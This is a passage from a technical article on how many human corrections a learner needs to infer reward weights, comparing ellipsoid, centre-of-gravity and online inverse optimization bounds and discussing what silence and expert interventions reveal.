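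The ellipsoid shrinks slowly when there are many weights. With d = 10, the learner throws away half of the ellipsoid, but the smallest ellipsoid around the other half also covers most of the discarded half and has about 95 per cent of the original volume.

**Candidates close to θ\* always survive.** A point θ that the cut removes has (θ − c) · v < 0. (The paper prints θ + c here, where θ − c is meant.) Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives

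(θ* − θ) · v > ε

Suppose θ and θ* differ by at most g in every coordinate. Then the left side is at most g times the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The absolute values of each option's entries add up to at most 1, so those of v, the difference between two options, add up to at most 2. Therefore 2g > ε, and the removed point θ is more than ε/2 away from θ* in some coordinate.

**The ellipsoid's volume therefore has a lower bound.** No cut removes any point within ε/2 of θ* in every coordinate, and these points form a cube with sides of length ε. If θ* lies in a corner of the allowed range, part of the cube is outside that range, but a cube with sides of length ε/2 always remains inside. A ball of radius ε/4 fits in this smaller cube, so the ellipsoid's volume can never be less than the ball's.

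The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the ellipsoid's volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, whose logarithm is d · ln(4√d/ε). Every correction lowers the logarithm of the volume by at least 1/(2(d+1)), so there can be at most 2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε) corrections.

The proof only needs the person to show an option that beats the learner's by more than ε, even if it isn't the best one. If the person offers an improvement that closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best option, the same argument works with αε in place of ε. For ten weights, a tolerance of 0.1 and improvements that close half the gap, asking for improvements instead of perfect demonstrations raises the worst-case limit only from 1,064 corrections to 1,217.

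### What the tolerance contributes

The learner doesn't need to know the tolerance ε, because it cuts through the centre whatever ε is. The tolerance matters because the person corrects the learner only when the loss exceeds ε, which guarantees that every cut passes at a distance from θ*.

If the person corrected every loss, however small, a correction would show only that (θ* − c) · v > 0. The learner would still never remove θ*, but an opponent could make its cuts pass arbitrarily close to θ*. The ellipsoid would then have no minimum size, so the corrections might never end.

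Even the best learner could not avoid this. When there is one unknown weight and the learner chooses between acting and abstaining, acting is right if θ* is above −R, so the right choice in each task depends on whether θ* is above some threshold. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) restates a classical result for this case. If θ* is one of c known values, an opponent can force the best possible learner to make exactly log₂ c mistakes, rounded down. That is 9 mistakes for a thousand possible values and 19 for a million. If θ* can be any number in an interval, the opponent can force mistakes without limit by always placing the threshold in the middle of the remaining range. A tolerance of ε stops this once the range is so narrow that a wrong choice loses less than ε.

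*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) traces this use of margins back to the Perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms. The Perceptron's margin is a gap in the data between the examples of two classes. In the correction problem, the margin is how large an error must be before the supervisor corrects it, and the options themselves may be arbitrarily close in value.

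An endless series of corrections need not mean a large total loss, since the errors can keep shrinking. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the person shows their choice in every round, and weights and options have length at most 1, a learner can keep its total loss to the order of √d over any number of rounds.

### Tasks that force mistakes on any learner

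A learner that chose its own tasks needed only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states, so the factor of d² may come from the ellipsoid method. Theorem 3 shows that some dependence on d is unavoidable when somebody else chooses the tasks. In the worst case, every learner then needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) corrections, even if it makes some of its choices at random. This bound leaves open whether the d² can be reduced to d.

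To prove this, Amin and colleagues draw each of the d weights at random between −1 and 1 and let an opponent set the tasks. Each task offers two options, one empty and one containing one unit of a single feature j, so the learner has to guess whether θ*ⱼ + Rⱼ is positive.

The opponent begins with R = 0 and asks about each feature in turn. The learner has no evidence yet, so any choice it makes is wrong half the time. A wrong choice leads to a correction unless the weight is within ε of 0.

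After this first pass, the learner knows roughly which weights are positive. The opponent then changes R so that this knowledge no longer helps. If θ*ⱼ is between 0 and 1, the opponent sets Rⱼ = −½, so that θ*ⱼ + Rⱼ is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. The choice of R tells the learner nothing new, because it depends only on facts the learner already has. The second pass is therefore like the first, but with intervals half as long. The passes continue until the intervals are so short that most wrong choices fall within the tolerance.

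The learner receives about d/2 corrections in each pass, and there are about log₂(1/ε) passes. A more careful count, which allows for weights within ε of the midpoint and for what the learner can infer when it isn't corrected, still gives an average of at least d/4 corrections per pass over ⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋ passes. Because this is an average over random weights, at least one θ* must require at least that many corrections.

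The opponent's tasks are decision problems, not just lists of vectors. The machine starts in the reference state. One action keeps it there forever, and the other moves it permanently to state j. With only these two actions, the opponent can force a number of corrections that grows in proportion to the number of states.

*Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) uses a similar opponent to show how many questions an algorithm must ask to find a point in an unknown region. The opponent halves a box along one coordinate at a time, always keeping the half that doesn't contain the algorithm's latest guess. This forces the algorithm to ask on the order of d · log(1/ε) questions. The opponent has to anticipate each guess, so the argument works only for algorithms that don't randomise. Drawing θ* at random extends it to algorithms that do.

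The two theorems leave a wide gap:

| Unknown weights (d) | Tolerance (ε) | Corrections any learner can be forced to need, on average | Corrections that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 76 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 1,064 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 1,571 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 121,027 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 125 | 167,539 |

The limit depends far more on the number of weights than on the tolerance. For ten weights, making the tolerance ten times stricter adds 507 corrections, while having ten times as many weights multiplies the limit by more than a hundred. Some of the gap comes from loose constants in both proofs. The rest comes from using an ellipsoid. Cutting the candidate set through its centre of gravity instead would replace d² with roughly d, but would take much more computation. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how many corrections a learner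 would need on tasks that weren't designed to defeat it.

### Corrections of single runs

The number of corrections needed changes when the person judges single actions instead of whole policies and responds to an error in state s with one run that starts from s.

It matters that the demonstration starts from s, because one from the beginning of the task could teach the learner something false. Suppose that half of all car journeys meet a green light and half meet a red one. A well-driven journey is worth 1.0 after a green light and 0.2 after a red one. The car overtakes a cyclist too closely, but only on the open road after a green light, and this mistake lowers the journey's value to 0.7.

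The person objects, goes back to the start and drives the whole route. They have an even chance of meeting a red light, so their journey is worth 0.6 on average, which is less than the 0.7 of the journey they objected to. A learner that assumed the demonstration was better than its own run would draw a wrong conclusion about θ*, and might cut θ* out of its ellipsoid. Half of the demonstrations would also get stuck at the light and never show how to pass a cyclist. If the person instead starts on the open road, behind the cyclist, the light has affected both journeys equally, and the person's is worth 1.0 compared with the learner's 0.7.

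A correction in state s can then count as a correction in a new task that starts in s. The learner knows the environment, so it can calculate the occupancy of its own policy from that state. If the learner's action in s loses more than ε, its policy also loses more than ε from s. If the person could supply the full occupancy of the best policy from s, the ellipsoid algorithm and its mistake bound would apply unchanged.

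In a report published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer was puzzled by this step. The original loss is an average over the task's starting states, so an error in a state where the task never starts, and which the machine rarely reaches, could have almost no effect on the loss. The reviewer asked whether the rule for single actions was stricter than the rule for whole policies.

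Judging each action is stricter than judging the whole policy. Suppose the car enters a certain narrow alley on one journey in 50, after 20 steps, and makes an error there that loses 0.5 in value. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of the policy from the start by 0.02 × 0.9²⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.1, a supervisor who judges actions objects to the error, while one who judges whole policies does not. We would probably want the stricter rule for rare but dangerous situations.

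The mistake bound still holds under the stricter rule. According to a footnote in the paper, the bound applies to any sequence of tasks, including one that an opponent adapts to the learner's behaviour, and the starting states are part of the task. Since an opponent could have set a task that starts in s, the bound already covers the case where the learner's own policy led it there.

The remaining difficulty is that a single demonstrated run is a random sample of the best policy's behaviour, and an unlucky one could look worse than the learner's own. Amin and colleagues therefore have the learner collect a batch of n corrections and make one cut based on their average. If v is the true difference in occupancy, each correction in the batch satisfies (θ* − c) · v > ε, so the average does too. This works only if c is the same in every inequality, so the learner must not change its estimate until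 the batch is complete.

The average the learner observes differs from the true average because the person stops after a limited number of steps and because their runs vary by chance. Rewards far in the future count for little, so with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, runs of 48 steps are long enough to keep the error due to stopping early below ε/3. A batch size of order 1/ε² keeps the error due to chance variation below ε/3 with high probability. The observed average then still has a margin of at least ε/3.

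Both errors also grow with the distance between c and θ*, and the centre of an ellipsoid can move outside the allowed range of weights. When that happens, the learner makes extra cuts through the centre, at right angles to the axis along which it is out of range, and keeps the side with the allowed values. These cuts require no corrections and never remove a possible θ*.

The smaller margin has little effect on the number of cuts. Reducing the protected distance around θ* from ε/2 to ε/6 raises the limit from 1,064 cuts to 1,306 for ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1. But each cut now requires a batch of corrections. The limit on the total number of corrections is of order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and it holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

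Tightening the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises this limit roughly a hundredfold, whereas it raised the original limit by about half. The batches would also be tedious for a real supervisor. If the same task arrives every morning and the learner gets it wrong, it will repeat the mistake, and the person will have to demonstrate the same solution each time, until the batch is full.

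## Can a better algorithm manage with fewer corrections?

The ellipsoid algorithm's limit on corrections grows with d² because each new ellipsoid includes many reward functions that the learner has just excluded. A learner that keeps the exact candidate set keeps them excluded, and its worst-case number of corrections grows only in proportion to d.

### Cutting through the centre of gravity

With d weights between −1 and 1, the candidate set starts as a cube. Each correction cuts the set along a plane, and the learner keeps exactly the piece on the correct side instead of enclosing it in an ellipsoid. The remaining set is therefore always a convex block with flat sides. The learner uses the block's centre of gravity c, the average of all its points, as its estimate. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

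A cut through the centre of gravity can divide the volume unevenly. In a triangle, a cut parallel to one side leaves 4/9 of the area next to the opposite corner and 5/9 on the other side. In a d-dimensional cone, a cut parallel to the base leaves (d/(d+1))^d of the volume in the piece with the tip. This fraction is 0.386 for d = 10 and falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as d grows. By Grünbaum's theorem, no convex body is divided more unevenly than a cone, so each side of the cut always has at least 1/e of the volume. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) bases its methods for a closely related problem on this theorem.

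Each correction therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the candidate set. With ten weights, the ellipsoid algorithm guarantees only that at most about 95 per cent remains after each cut, so one cut through the centre of gravity guarantees as much reduction as ten ellipsoid cuts.

The candidate set also has a minimum size, for the same reason as before. When Amin and colleagues show that every removed point is more than ε/2 away from θ* in some coordinate, they don't use the shape of the set. A cube with sides of length ε/2 therefore survives every cut. The volume starts at 2^d and never falls below (ε/2)^d, so it can shrink by a factor of at most (4/ε)^d. Each correction lowers the logarithm of the volume by at least 0.459, which limits the number of corrections to

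d · ln(4/ε) / 0.459 ≈ 2.18 · d · ln(4/ε)

For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is 80 corrections instead of 1,064. Neither paper contains it, but it follows from combining their results. An opponent can force any learner to need on the order of d · log(1/ε) corrections. The bound has the same form, so for small tolerances no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

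In the parking example, the candidate set starts as a square. The first correction, with v = (−0.3, 0.4), removes exactly half of it because the square is symmetric about its centre. The estimate moves from (0, 0) to (−0.25, 0.41), close to the ellipsoid algorithm's (−0.28, 0.38). But the ellipsoid algorithm keeps 77 per cent of its starting circle, which was already larger than the square.

A learner given ε could cut deeper. The correction implies that (θ* − c) · v > ε, so the learner could discard every point x with (x − c) · v ≤ ε. This cut never removes θ*, but it can pass arbitrarily close to θ* and remove part of the protected cube, which would break the proof. A cut through the centre removes less but keeps the guarantee.

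The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The centre of gravity of a ten-dimensional block with a hundred faces has no simple formula. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the centre-of-gravity method of Gollapudi and colleagues takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations in each of T rounds. A learner that makes cuts only after corrections has far fewer faces to handle, but the calculation still takes a lot of computing.

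An approximate centre is enough, though, and the learner can get one by averaging random points from the set. Gollapudi and colleagues use a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts that miss the centre by a distance t. Each side then still has at least

1/e − 2t(d+1)/w

of the volume, where w is the width of the set in the direction of the cut. For ten weights and a miss of 1 per cent of the width, a correction removes at least 15 per cent of the set. The limit rises from 80 corrections to 230, still far below 1,064.

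### Counting total loss instead of corrections

A satnav can learn without the driver objecting, because it recommends a route and then records which route the driver takes. Researchers call this problem online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation. In each round, the learner receives a set of options, recommends one, and then sees the person's choice, whether or not the recommendation was good. The learner tries to minimise its total loss over all rounds, known as regret. There is no tolerance below which errors are ignored, so an error of 0.01 counts a tenth as much as an error of 0.1.

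Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the problem in 2017 and solved it with gradient descent. After each round, their learner shifts its estimate slightly in the direction of v, the person's option minus its own. The total loss over T rounds is at most of order √T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. The total can keep growing, though, and the bound doubles when the number of rounds quadruples.

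Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the order to d · log T by using centres of gravity. Without a tolerance, points close to θ* can be ruled out, so the candidate set can shrink towards nothing. They therefore thicken the set by adding all the points within a distance of 1/T, and use the centre of gravity of the larger set, whose volume can never fall below that of a ball of radius 1/T. Any round with a loss above about 50d/T (or twice that, depending on how far apart the options are) shrinks the thickened set's volume by at least a tenth, so there can be only on the order of d · log T such rounds. The remaining rounds lose so little that their losses add up to at most on the order of d. The distance 1/T thus plays the same role as ε in the correction problem.

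Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same order of total loss with much less computation. They use the online Newton step, which summarises past rounds in a d × d matrix instead of keeping an exact candidate set, so the computation in each round doesn't grow with T.

A logarithm grows slowly, but it never stops growing. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a limit that doesn't depend on T, though it grows exponentially with d. Whether a learner could keep its total loss finite forever, with only a moderate dependence on d, remained open until 2026, when several results arrived within a few weeks:

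- Dewasurendra proved a limit of order d. The learner takes a weighted vote among a huge number of tests, and the work per round grows like T raised to a power of order d.
- Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, reached order d with only about d² operations per round, plus the work of finding the best option for a known reward.
- Shinsaku Sakaue, writing alone, then reached order √d with a randomised method. The constant in front of √d is 2²¹, about two million, and no polynomial limit on the running time is known.
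- In October, Gupta and colleagues proved that a deterministic learner running in polynomial time can keep its total loss below 13√d forever, if θ* and all the options have length at most 1.

No learner can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d. Suppose that each weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, at random. In round i, the learner chooses between plus one unit and minus one unit of feature i. It has no evidence about that weight yet, so it is wrong half the time, and each error adds 2/√d to the loss. After d rounds, the average total loss is √d.

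### How the October algorithm works

Both efficient 2026 algorithms keep an estimate p and a matrix H, and never rule out any reward function. Cai and colleagues describe H as a metric, a way of measuring distance that can vary by direction. The metric starts as ordinary distance. Each time the learner sees that the person's option differs from its own, it stretches the metric along v to record that it now knows more about that direction. It then moves the estimate along H⁻¹v, taking longer steps in directions it has explored less.

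The total loss depends on the speed of the stretching. With a single weight, adding a fixed amount to H in every round makes the squared step sizes shrink like 1/t, so their sum grows like log T. Cai and colleagues scale each stretch so that the squared step sizes shrink like 1/t². This sum stays bounded as T grows, which removes the logarithm from the total loss.

However, each of their stretches permanently increases the measured distance between the estimate and θ*. The stretches therefore have to be small, of order 1/d, which increases the total loss by a factor of √d.

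Gupta and colleagues make much larger stretches and remove them when they are out of date. After each round in which the options differ, their learner does the following:

1. It calculates v and rescales it to length 1.
2. It moves p along H⁻¹v. The length of the move depends on a constant α, equal to 1/(3√d) when θ* has length at most 1.
3. Every earlier stretch has a zone around the place where the learner made it. If p leaves that zone during the move, the learner removes the stretch from H, and the rest of the path bends accordingly.
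4. It adds a new stretch along v, with a zone centred on the new estimate.

In the parking example, θ* can be up to √2 long, so α is 1/3. The first correction moves the estimate from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.27), which is enough for the learner to choose option B if given the same task again. A second correction in the same direction would move the estimate by 0.30 instead of 0.33, because of the first stretch.

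Without step 3, the learner could get stuck. If the person's choices kept pointing in the same direction, each new stretch would make H larger along that direction by a factor of 9/8, and the steps would shrink so quickly that the estimate could move at most 3/√d in total. With 100 weights, that limit is 0.3, while θ* may be at a distance of 1.

The proof tracks the squared distance between p and θ*, as measured by H. A move after a large error reduces this distance, and a new stretch increases it by an amount that depends on the square of the error. When the learner removes a stretch, this reverses enough of the increase for the squared terms to cancel. Between adding a stretch and removing it, the squared distance therefore falls by at least α times the error. The squared distance starts at no more than 1, and the stretches that the learner never removes add at most 9/8, so the errors sum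 to at most (17/8)/α, or 6.375√d. Two options of length 1 can be a distance of 2 apart, so the loss in a round can be up to twice the error in this calculation. The total loss is therefore at most 12.75√d.

Colosseum, an AI system built on Gemini 4, found this proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

### From total loss to a number of corrections

In the correction problem, the learner doesn't see the person's choice after a small error. It can still use the October algorithm by running it only on the rounds with corrections and leaving p and H unchanged in the others. The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an opponent adapts to the learner, so it also holds for the sequence of corrected tasks. Known task rewards cancel out here too.

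The losses in the corrected rounds add up to at most 12.75√d, and each of them is larger than ε. There must therefore be fewer than

12.75√d / ε

corrections. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 403. The learner doesn't need to know ε or the number of rounds.

This figure holds when θ* has length at most 1. Amin and colleagues let every weight range from −1 to 1, so θ* can have length up to √d, which makes the limit on the total loss √d times higher. The total loss in corrected rounds is then at most 12.75d, and there are fewer than 12.75d/ε corrections.

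| Unknown weights (d) | Tolerance (ε) | Ellipsoid | Centre of gravity | From total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,064 | 80 | 1,274 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 130 | 12,749 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,027 | 804 | 12,749 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 167,539 | 1,306 | 127,499 |

The new limit on the number of corrections is always weaker than the centre-of-gravity bound. With ten weights, it is also weaker than the ellipsoid bound. With many weights, it is tighter than the ellipsoid bound, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the other two grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

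The October algorithm has the advantage of also limiting the total loss from corrected errors. The centre-of-gravity bound limits only the number of corrections, to 80. A single loss in this scaling is at most 4, so that bound guarantees only that the total is at most 320. At a tolerance of 0.01, the same calculation gives 520, because the bound allows more corrections. The October algorithm keeps the total at or below 127.5 for any tolerance, so at most 127 of the corrected errors can have a loss above 1, and at most 63 can have a loss above 2.

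Someone who mainly dislikes being interrupted would therefore prefer the centre-of-gravity learner, and someone who worries about serious errors might prefer the October learner. Neither limit includes the losses from errors the person doesn't correct.

The October algorithm is also practical to run. Updating the estimate after the t-th correction takes on the order of td² + t²d arithmetic operations, or about 110,000 for the hundredth correction with ten weights. But a learner can be fast and still need few corrections. Vaidya's method, which Cai and colleagues mention in connection with minimising functions, cuts through a different centre that is much easier to compute. The number of cuts it needs is on the order of d times a logarithm, and the protected cube around θ* limits the number of corrections in the same way.

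Learners can also do better if the tasks are less varied than the number of weights suggests. Cai and colleagues give a version of their algorithm whose total loss is at most 84k when the options differ in only k independent directions, even if the learner doesn't know k in advance. For example, if a car's options differ only in speed and noise, the other things its owner cares about don't raise this bound. With 1,000 weights of total length at most 1 and k = 2, the total loss is at most 168, compared with 403 under the October guarantee.

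### If the person also reported the size of the loss

All of these learners find out that their choice was bad, but not how bad. The size of the loss would be very useful, because each correction would then give the learner an equation instead of an inequality. For example, if a person says that the learner's choice was worse by exactly 0.15, the learner can calculate θ* · v, since it knows R and both options.

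Suppose the learner always uses an estimate that satisfies all the equations so far. If the v of a new correction were a linear combination of earlier ones, the estimate would already give the correct value of θ* · v, and the learner would have chosen the person's option. Each correction's v must therefore be linearly independent of the earlier ones, and at most d vectors can be independent. With ten weights, the person makes at most ten corrections, however small the tolerance is.

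Cai and colleagues use this argument to study total loss. They show that knowing the sizes does not improve the order √d, because the learner learns each loss's size only after suffering it. Exact sizes can therefore greatly reduce the number of corrections without reducing the worst-case total loss.

We can't expect people to give exact sizes. From "about 0.15", the learner could conclude only that θ* · v lies in some range, so the argument about independent directions would no longer work. Still, the gap between 80 corrections and 10 suggests that it may be worth asking how serious an error was, even if the answer is rough.

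### Corrections that are better but not best

Like the ellipsoid algorithm, the centre-of-gravity learner can work with corrections that aren't the best option. If every correction closes at least half of the gap to the best option, the learner's limit for ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1 rises from 80 to 95 corrections.

The limit from total loss is more sensitive. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof works if, in every round, the person's choice is at least as good as the learner's by the person's own standards, and the same is true of the October algorithm. But "total loss" then means the total amount by which the person's options beat the learner's, rather than the amount by which the best options would have beaten them. If each correction closes half of the gap between the learner's option and the best one, an improvement may be as small as ε/2, so the limit on the number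 of corrections doubles, from 1,274 to 2,549. The limit on the total loss compared with the best options also doubles, from 127.5 to 255.

These guarantees are very weak if improvements can be arbitrarily small. For example, a satnav might repeatedly propose routes that take half an hour too long, and the driver might respond each time with a route that is five seconds faster. The guarantees limit the sum of the five-second improvements, but that sum can be a tiny fraction of the time lost.

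Gollapudi and colleagues study an even weaker kind of feedback. The learner offers a short list of options, and the person picks something at least as good as the best option on the list. If the list has only one item, the person can accept it every time, and the learner finds out nothing. Even with longer lists, the total loss can grow exponentially with d.

In the proof, the learner has one reasonably good option, worth 0.2, and a huge number of others that point in nearly unrelated directions. One of these is worth 0.8, and the learner doesn't know which. Unless its list happens to include that one, the person picks the option worth 0.2. The learner loses 0.6 and can conclude only that the best option wasn't on its list. The number of options grows exponentially with d, so the search can take exponentially long.

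This can't happen under the correction protocol, provided that each correction improves on the learner's proposal, even modestly. If the learner proposes the option worth 0.2, the loss of 0.6 exceeds the tolerance and the person has to show something better. Every other option except the best one is worth at most 0.08, so the person has to reveal the best one at once. If the person sometimes shows an option that is worse than the learner's, none of these limits applies as it stands.

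### When every wrong option is clearly worse

Without a tolerance, an opponent can force mistakes forever by offering options that are closer and closer in value. The number of mistakes can still be finite if the options are never too close in value.

For the setting where the learner sees every choice, Kitaoka assumes that some set of weights makes the person's choice beat every other relevant option by at least a fixed margin m in every possible task. Under this assumption, the learner makes only finitely many mistakes, large or small, however many tasks arrive. It changes its estimate only after a mistake.

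Kitaoka proves this for several methods. If weights and options have length at most 1, a form of gradient descent makes at most 32/m² mistakes, where m is the margin, however many weights there are. For a margin of 0.1, that is 3,200 mistakes. With the same margin and ten weights, the online Newton step makes at most about 3,600. Its limit grows roughly in proportion to 1/m, so it is lower than gradient descent's when the margin is small enough.

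The size of the margin depends on the options. If the person always picks five items out of ten, and the weights have a total length of at most 1, the margin is at least 0.11. For general yes-or-no decisions about ten features, Kitaoka can guarantee only a margin of about one 16-millionth, which makes the limit on mistakes too large to be useful.

These margins may not hold under the person's own weights. Suppose the person values the fifth-best item at 0.31 and the sixth-best at 0.30. Swapping them loses only 0.01 of value, so a supervisor with a tolerance of 0.1 would ignore the swap. The learner would never receive the person's choice in that task and could repeat the mistake indefinitely. Kitaoka's margin of 0.11 is above the tolerance, but it comes from a different set of weights, which ranks the ten items in the same order and spaces their values evenly.

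The result is much stronger if the margin does hold under the person's own reward function, θ* + R, and exceeds ε. Every wrong choice then has a loss above the tolerance, so the person corrects every mistake, and the limits on corrections become limits on all mistakes. With ten weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the centre-of-gravity learner would make at most 80 wrong choices in total, and every other choice would be optimal. The October guarantee also improves on Kitaoka's figures in this case. When weights and options have length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 under the person's own reward function allows at most 403 mistakes with ten weights.

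Whether such a margin exists depends on the tasks. An opponent who sets the task rewards can always eliminate it by choosing an R that makes two options almost equal in value. Ordinary tasks often lack the margin too. For example, two routes to work may differ by only a few seconds. Without the margin, a supervisor may stay silent whether the choice is the best one or slightly worse.

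## What does the absence of a correction tell the learner?

All the algorithms with limits on corrections leave their estimates unchanged when the person says nothing, which happens in nearly every round of a long sequence of tasks. If the person is watching and the learner knows ε, those rounds contain evidence about θ* too.

### Silence as a set of inequalities

Suppose the learner chooses option x and the person lets it pass. Then no available option y is better than x by more than ε:

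(θ* + R) · (y − x) ≤ ε for every y

In the example with one weight, the learner abstained at R = −0.2 and nobody corrected it. Acting was therefore better than abstaining by at most 0.1, so θ* is at most 0.3. The correction at R = −0.1 implies that θ* is above 0.2, so θ* lies between 0.2 and 0.3. If the learner takes the midpoint, 0.25, as its estimate, it correctly abstains at R = −0.5 and avoids the second correction.

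Each policy gives one inequality, but the learner doesn't have to list them all. To test whether a candidate θ is consistent with the absence of a correction, it finds the best policy for θ + R and checks that the policy's value under θ + R is at most ε above that of x.

Silence never counts against the learner's current estimate, because the learner chose x as the best option under that estimate. It rules out only candidates under which x would have been bad enough to draw a correction, and sometimes it rules out none. On the quiet roads where close passing can take up at most 10 per cent of the time, passing cyclists closely loses at most 0.1 even if its weight is −1. That is too little to draw a correction, so years of silence on those roads are consistent with every possible weight. If close passing could take up 20 per cent of the time, a single uncorrected drive would show that the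 weight is at least −0.5.

Using silence can invalidate a learner's mistake bound, which relies on a small cube of candidates around θ* that no cut removes. When an uncorrected loss is only just below ε, the boundary of the inequality inferred from silence passes very close to θ* and cuts through this cube. Replacing ε with 2ε in the inequality prevents this. As in the original proof, swapping θ* for any θ in the cube changes the comparison between two options by at most ε, so the looser inequality never removes θ. With this change, a centre-of-gravity learner can use silence without raising its limit on the number of corrections.

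The ellipsoid algorithm benefits less from a missing correction. If a cut removes only a small piece far from the centre, the smallest ellipsoid around the rest is the old ellipsoid. With ten weights, a missing correction shrinks the ellipsoid only if the cut's boundary passes within a tenth of the ellipsoid's half-width from the centre.

When an opponent chooses the tasks, using silence can improve the learner's worst-case bound only by a constant factor. Amin and colleagues' lower bound already applies to learners that use silence. In the opponent's first pass, for example, they count silence as showing that a weight is at most ε or at least −ε. The centre-of-gravity learner matches the order of that bound without using silence.

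### Experts of known quality

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related kind of evidence. The learner observes one expert who acts optimally and others who don't, such as a professional racing driver and less skilled drivers. It also knows a limit on how much value each of the others loses compared with the optimal expert, whatever the starting state. When a policy goes uncorrected, the learner similarly knows that the policy loses at most ε, but only on average over the starting states.

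In their simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A, the other expert takes action B, and both then behave identically. The optimal expert's choice implies that the reward for A is at least as high as the reward for B. If the other expert loses at most ε by choosing B, the reward for A is also at most ε higher. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, this upper bound rules out 81 per cent of the reward pairs that fit the optimal expert's choice.

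In general, each additional expert adds linear constraints on how bad the actions the optimal expert avoids can be. The constraints add nothing if the two experts behave identically, or if the limit ε is as large as the largest possible loss. They are also weak for actions the less skilled expert seldom takes. If that expert takes an action a quarter of the time in some state, the action may be up to 4ε worse than the best one there.

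The extra constraints also require more data, because the learner has to estimate the less skilled experts' behaviour from samples. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can be much higher when those experts choose their actions at random and take some of them rarely. A learner in the correction protocol doesn't need these samples because it knows its own policy exactly. But it gets no optimal demonstration in a silent round, so it knows that no option is much better than its own, but not which option is best.

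### Expert Intervention Learning

*Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL) is the most direct attempt in robotics to use silence. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) designed it for an expert who watches a robot and takes over when necessary. They assume the expert considers some combinations of states and actions "good enough". While the robot stays within this region, the expert leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the region, the expert takes control and brings it back.

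The robot learns a score C(s, a) for how bad action a is in state s, and always takes the action with the lowest score. The tolerance ε becomes a threshold on this score. The scale of the score is arbitrary, so the threshold's value is too, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. The timing of an intervention determines how the robot uses each part of a run:

| Part of the run | Assumption | Constraint | Penalty for violating it |
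|---|---|---|---|
| Well before the intervention | The action was good enough | C(s, a) ≤ ε | max(0, C(s, a) − ε) |
| Just before the intervention | The action was not good enough | C(s, a) > ε | max(0, ε − C(s, a)) |
| During the intervention | The expert's action a was the best | C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′ | The sum over a′ of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) |

If the expert never intervenes, the whole run counts as good enough.

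Ideally, the robot would minimise the number of violated constraints, but that is a hard optimisation problem. The penalties in the last column, called hinge losses, are easier to minimise because they grow steadily with the size of the violation. With ε = 0, a good-enough action with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total penalty, while one with a score of −0.2 adds nothing. A weight λ sets the importance of copying the expert relative to respecting the threshold.

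The designer has to decide how many steps count as "just before". The robot can also treat the expert's first few steps as bad, because a skidding car is in a bad position even when the expert is steering it well.

The score doesn't have to follow from any reward function. EIL therefore learns how to act without identifying θ*.

### Learning one contour of the value function

Spencer and colleagues argue that a robot must ask the expert everywhere to learn to act optimally everywhere, but can quickly learn a level set of the value function if it only needs to act well enough. A level set is like a contour line on a map. Someone who wants to stay above a flood needs to know where the flood line runs, but not the height of every hill. Similarly, the robot needs to know which actions are on the acceptable side of the threshold, but it can rank two acceptable actions in the wrong order without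 being corrected.

This is a good explanation of why silence is useful, but it doesn't include a proof of how many samples silence saves. The contour the robot learns is also specific to one threshold and one task. A stricter supervisor would produce a different contour, and so would the same supervisor in a task with a different R. A learner that knew θ* could add the new R and plan again, but one that has learned only the old contour can't work out the new one.

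The theoretical guarantee addresses a circular problem. The states in the data depend on the robot's policy, and training on the data changes the policy. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, adds the results to all its earlier data and fits a new score to everything. Theorem 1 states that after N rounds, at least one of the policies has an average penalty, on the states that it visits itself, of at most

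(average penalty of the best single score for all N rounds) + (average regret)

The average regret is how much higher the average penalty is for the robot's successive scores, each evaluated on the data from its own round, than for that best single score. It falls roughly as 1/N if the penalties are strongly convex. The proof is that the best of the N policies can't be worse than their average, which is at most the sum above by the definition of regret.

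A low penalty doesn't guarantee few interventions, though. A score that equals ε for every action in every state has zero penalty in all three rows of the table, but the robot can't use it to choose between actions. Requiring scores to clear the threshold by a fixed margin would rule out this constant score.

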